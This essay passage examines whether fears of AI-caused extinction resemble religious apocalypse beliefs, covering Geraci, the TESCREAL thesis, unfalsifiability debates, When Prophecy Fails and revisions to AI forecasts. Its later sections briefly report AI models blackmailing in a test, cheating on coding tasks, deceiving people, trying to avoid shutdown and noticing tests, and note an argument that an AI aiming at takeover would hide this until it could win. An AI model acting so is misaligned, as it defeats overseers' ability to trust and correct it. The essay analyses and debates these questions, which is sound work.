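The best-known academic comparison is by Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds three main elements in early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to receive purified bodies to live in there. He finds the same elements in popular books about robots and AI, mainly those by Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

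Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, explains the parallel with religion through the ideas of Moravec and Kurzweil, who complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and then die. They expect machines to become far more intelligent than people within decades, and people to escape death by "uploading" their minds, or copying them into computers. They think computers might even simulate the dead so exactly that the dead would in effect live again. In their view, the evolution of technology, rather than God, makes this inevitable.

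The parallel is close, but it fits AGI enthusiasts better than people who fear extinction. Kurzweil has called his own work a "spiritual quest", and the books Geraci studied are by people who look forward to the change. Geraci describes hopes of immortality and resurrection, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom are known mainly for arguing that a powerful AI would probably have the wrong goals. Many people who worry about AI share some of Kurzweil's hopes, as Ruby's wedding speech showed, but a person can fear AI without wanting to upload their mind.

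The comparison with religion also works for some enthusiasts who care little about uploading. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that Marc Andreessen's manifesto reads like a creed. He writes "we believe in evolution" twice and says that people will become "fully human" by developing AI.

Geraci thinks Western writers got these ideas from the religious culture around them, and contrasts these writers with the Japanese. In Shinto, spiritual power can be present in rocks, trees and manufactured objects. When Japanese factories introduced industrial robots, they sometimes had Shinto priests perform rituals, and Geraci connects this tradition with the public's readiness to accept robots. This is good evidence that religion affects how people feel about robots, but weaker evidence that it explains predictions about superintelligence. Japan also has its own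 tradition of belief in a final age. Hughes describes the thirteenth-century monk Nichiren, who taught that the world had entered a degenerate age and founded one of the country's most successful Buddhist schools.

### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru proposed that seven overlapping ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. They call these ideologies TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians and cosmists hope that people will spread through space and become, or create, minds very different from ours. Singularitarians want to bring about superhuman AI.

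According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres regards the bundle as a secular religion that includes both the people who fear AI and the accelerationists. Their quarrel is a "clash of eschatologies", meaning rival doctrines about how the world will end. Torres thinks both sides want to spread a vast civilisation across the galaxies and disagree mostly about when society will be ready for superintelligence. The parallels with Christianity include immortality, a paradise without suffering, and resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, likewise compares the two sides to denominations.

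Brennan objects in Asterisk that people can share the premises of a debate without sharing a belief. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats might notice mainly that they all want voters to choose their leaders. The peasant would be right about that, but wrong to conclude that the two parties want the same thing. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think AI will help determine humanity's future, but Yudkowsky wants to stop it and Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed.

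Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. This disagreement is a serious problem for the idea that they share a single faith. But Brennan also concedes that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are similar in many ways, comparing them to Lutherans, who most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

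Torres writes that the atheists who invented these ideologies were looking for the meaning and hope that religion used to provide. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933. By that standard, plenty of political parties and charities would be religions too.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the thesis "highly polemical" and says it leaves out parts of AI's history that don't fit. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, spent decades on neural networks largely because he wanted to understand the brain. Lazar also says that few scholars have seriously engaged with the thesis because Gebru and Torres attack critics on social media. Torres replies that the idea is still new, that more people are using it, and that there is good reason to be upset about a powerful and often racist movement.

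The thesis helps trace intellectual influences, such as Yudkowsky's on OpenAI and effective altruism's on Anthropic. But showing that the ideology drives the race would require evidence that the companies would behave differently without it. Investors who hope to make a lot of money from AI would have a reason to race even if transhumanism didn't exist.

### The argument that it is just another apocalypse

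Critics who compare the fear of AI to religion often imply that the fear is mistaken. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, comes close to saying so outright. He thinks the similarities make the warnings less relevant to policy and "more interesting as an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". In full, the argument would go something like this:

1. The belief that AGI may end the world has the form of an apocalypse.
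2. People adopt such beliefs because the beliefs meet a psychological need.
3. All earlier predictions of this form have failed.
4. So this one is probably false as well.

Thelot supports the first premise with a six-step story that he finds in most predictions of the end of the world and applies to AI. The story also fits dangers that most people consider real.

| Step | AI, in Thelot's account | Nuclear war | Climate change |
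|---|---|---|---|
| A flawed world | Imperfect bodies and minds | Hostile nations in an arms race | An economy that runs on coal and oil |
| A prophecy | AI will free us from our bodies | Physicists warn about the bomb | Scientists warn about warming |
| Trials | Lost jobs and social upheaval | Crises such as Cuba in 1962 | Floods, fires and failed harvests |
| Survival at stake | A misaligned superintelligence | All-out war | Extreme warming |
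| Rescue | Researchers solve alignment | A disarmament treaty | Clean energy and a treaty |
| A better world | Abundance and digital life | Lasting peace | A green economy |

The form of a belief is not enough to discredit it. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and asteroids do hit the Earth. His AI story also combines the enthusiasts' prophecy with the pessimists' catastrophe, so many people on either side would accept only half of it. Torres rejects the whole story and still expects the race to AGI to end in human extinction, so dismissing beliefs for their form would mean dismissing Torres's as well.

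A sceptic can reply that physics supports the warnings about nuclear war and climate change. Climate models published since the 1970s have predicted later warming fairly well, and nobody has a comparable model of how a superintelligence would behave. This is a good reason to be less sure about AI, but it is an argument about evidence and doesn't depend on the comparison with religion.

The second premise is true of some people. Torres has said that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole" after a loss of faith, and the 80,000 Hours host Luisa Rodriguez described the thrill of discovering that existential risks were real. The promise of immortality could plainly attract someone who is afraid of dying. It is harder to see what need is met by believing that you and your children will soon be killed, though the belief can still provide friends and a sense of purpose.

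Even if every believer had such motives, the belief could be true. A woman may study cancer because her mother died of it, but that has no bearing on whether her theory of tumours is correct. But motives matter when we rely on someone's judgement because we can't check the argument. If a person would have believed in the danger whatever the evidence, their belief is not evidence of it. The same applies to sceptics. Most of us would rather not think that our children are in danger, and some people who dismiss the risk have invested in AI. Hughes cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's remark that most predictions of digital immortality fall within the predictor's own expected lifetime, which suggests wishful thinking among enthusiasts.

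The third premise seems the strongest. Thelot points to a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. But nobody would have survived to add a correct prediction of human extinction, so the list would contain only failures however large the danger had been. For predictions of smaller disasters, the record is mixed. In the late 1990s people warned that computers would fail on January 1, 2000, because old software stored only the last two digits of the year. Very little happened, and many analysts believe this was because governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and new equipment. A list of failed predictions would include this one even if the warning prevented the disaster.

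Much also depends on what we compare AI with. Suppose we treat all 200 predictions as similar to the one about AI. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, divides 1 by the number of trials plus 2. This gives 1 in 202, or about 0.5%, which is far below what most people in AI safety believe but would still be an alarming chance of everyone dying. It isn't a serious estimate for AI, because most of the predictions on the list came from scripture and AI researchers don't base theirs on it. Comparing AI with scientists' warnings about new technologies would give a higher figure, but we would have to argue about which warnings to count.

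The comparison with religion is a good reason to distrust confidently predicted dates and to ask whether a believer has considered the alternatives, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI would resist being switched off.

### Whether the belief is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the case for doom is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would show it to be wrong. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work. They object that Yudkowsky and Soares make predictions about superintelligence but hardly any testable ones about the AIs we have. When today's AIs behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares say they may only be playing a part. The Mechanize founders compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which is possible but would need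 some evidence.

The founders call this method closer to theology than to science because, in their view, it is wrong and doesn't try to explain what people can see, which even someone who thinks the Earth is flat is trying to do. They say Yudkowsky and Soares build long chains of reasoning about an ideal being that doesn't exist, explain it with parables, and end with a choice between salvation and extinction. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models, or how easy it would be to make AIs at this level behave in a friendly way.

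Yudkowsky and Soares cite some evidence from existing AIs, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, one that often cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They think this is what you would expect from AIs with alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and admire Hitler, so the evidence fits human drives better.

A LessWrong user called S.K. replied to the essay almost paragraph by paragraph. S.K. argued that some AI behaviour doesn't look human, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals, and that human drives in AIs would be little comfort anyway, because humans have committed genocide. S.K.'s best point is that no existing AI could take over the world or survive without people. An AI with the goal of taking over would therefore have no reason to try yet, so the fact that AIs rarely try isn't much evidence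 that they never would.

This is a fair answer, but it also shows why the critics are frustrated. If AIs' good behaviour doesn't count against the theory until they are strong enough to win, the strongest evidence against it will come only when it is too late to matter. The claim "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is technically falsifiable, since Yudkowsky would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence and people were still alive years later. But nobody can safely do that experiment. Scientists can't test an all-out nuclear war either, so they test parts of the theory about its effects, such as how much smoke a burning city produces.

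Both sides could do the same for AI by agreeing in advance on observations that would favour one theory over the other. The cases of blackmail and cheating don't help much, because both sides can explain them. A better test might be whether hidden goals become rarer or more common as AIs become more capable, if researchers can find reliable ways to detect them. Barnett and colleagues should accept such a test too. They argue that companies will make AI safe gradually, by fixing problems as they appear, and this can also look true until it fails. They have a financial interest in being right, since their critics say their company's work will destroy the world.

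### "When Prophecy Fails"

If the predicted date for AGI passes and nothing happens, many educated people would expect those who believed in it to believe more strongly than before. This expectation comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They had secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who said she received messages from aliens. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before.

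No saucer came. Early in the morning of the 21st, Martin received a message that her group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity then called newspapers to spread the news. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. He argued that believers who had given up a great deal and had each other's support could relieve the discomfort by winning converts, since the belief would seem more plausible if more people shared it.

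In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and concluded that the book's main claims are false. Martin's followers had tried to win converts for months before the flood was due. They sent her messages to magazines, and one of them told visiting teenagers that they were among only 144,000 people who would be saved. The group fell apart soon after the predicted date. Martin told a UFO magazine the next year that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and none of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

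The researchers had also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual status and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers didn't come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Martin wrote the message that became the book's main evidence only after he returned and announced that his doubts were gone. Another observer pretended to receive messages from aliens. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the authors and their paid observers made up a third of the group.

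Later studies of other groups mostly did not replicate Festinger's finding. Jehovah's Witnesses, for example, tried less often to convert people after their predictions failed. Kelly thinks scholars have overestimated how often groups survive failed predictions, because groups that collapse leave less behind to study.

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruitment is too narrow. Martin and her two closest followers gave up the flood prophecy but became even more committed to their belief in aliens. Kelly counts only belief in the failed prophecy and the explanation for its failure, so he doesn't consider this a case of belief surviving. Both men can be right, but the difference matters for AI because a person who stops predicting AGI in 2027 may still expect it in 2035, just as Martin went on expecting messages from space.

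Kelly's findings also weaken the evidence for one of the rationalists' own ideas about cults. A LessWrong post, also called *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, points out that Yudkowsky drew on Festinger's book in his essay on how groups lose their moderates after a disappointment. He may still be right, but one of the best-known examples of the idea no longer supports it.

### How AI forecasters revise their dates

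Forecasts of superhuman AI have a long record of failure. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create it within 30 years. In 2001 Yudkowsky, then in his early twenties, expected his own institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. He has since disowned what he wrote at that age.

| Forecast | Date given | Result so far |
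|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | The means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023 | Missed, though he allowed for any date up to 2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses humans by 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 | Still open |
| "AI 2027", April 2025 | AI better than the best human coders in early 2027 | Still open |

"AI 2027," by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, is a detailed scenario of how superintelligence might arrive by the end of 2027. When it came out, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was somewhat more likely. In December 2025 he and his co-authors published a new forecasting model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their old one had, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI would speed up research before then. In November 2026 they moved their dates earlier again because of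 signs of faster progress at Anthropic. They now expected an AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, about when the original scenario had it.

The "AI 2027" group moved its dates later more than a year before the deadline, published its reasons, and then moved the dates earlier when the evidence changed. The believers in Festinger's story behaved differently, as someone protecting a failed prophecy waits until the date has passed and then finds a later one. Honest forecasters should revise in both directions, because anyone who can tell that next year's forecast will be later should move the current one later now.

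The size of the changes is less reassuring. A forecast that moves by about three years and then back within 20 months is too imprecise to plan a career around, and it may depend too much on the latest report. The forecasters also chose the new evidence and how to interpret it. They could still be wrong about 2027. If they are, the best sign of good faith will be that they say so plainly and lower their confidence in the next date.

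### What AI has achieved since

Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. In *Engineering Prophecies* (2018), Geraci wrote that Moravec's vision looked hardly any closer than it had in the 1980s. He noted that Kurzweil was working on suggested email replies at Google, and doubted that such work would lead to godlike machines. He was right about uploading, which still isn't close. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anyone who took the religious tone of the predictions in 2018 as evidence that AI was making little progress would have been badly misled.

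Yudkowsky has sometimes forecast better than less worried colleagues. In 2021 he and Paul Christiano published their odds that an AI would be good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% and Christiano less than 8%. AIs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Using 16% and 8%, their Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.85 (lower is better), so both were much too doubtful. Yudkowsky does, then, sometimes make predictions that could prove him wrong, though this one was about how fast AI would improve, not whether it would be dangerous.

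Warnings about how AIs would behave have a mixed record. Researchers long predicted that capable AIs might deceive people, cheat to get a reward or try to avoid being shut down, and AIs have done all of these things in tests. People who considered such behaviour pure science fiction were wrong, but this doesn't show that AIs would try to kill everyone. Some models also suspect when they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

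Other warnings have held up less well. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of a language model called GPT-2 because it feared misuse, but little harm followed the release. Yudkowsky used to expect that a small project might build an AI that went from unremarkable to vastly superhuman in days or even hours. So far AI has improved over years, at large companies, with the public using each version. Many readers of Bostrom's story about an AI that turns the world into paperclips also came to expect machines that would follow instructions so literally that disaster resulted, but today's chatbots usually understand what people mean. Yudkowsky replies that he always expected a superintelligence to understand us, and that the problem is whether it will care. Neither the behavior of today's chatbots nor the age of the story can settle that question.
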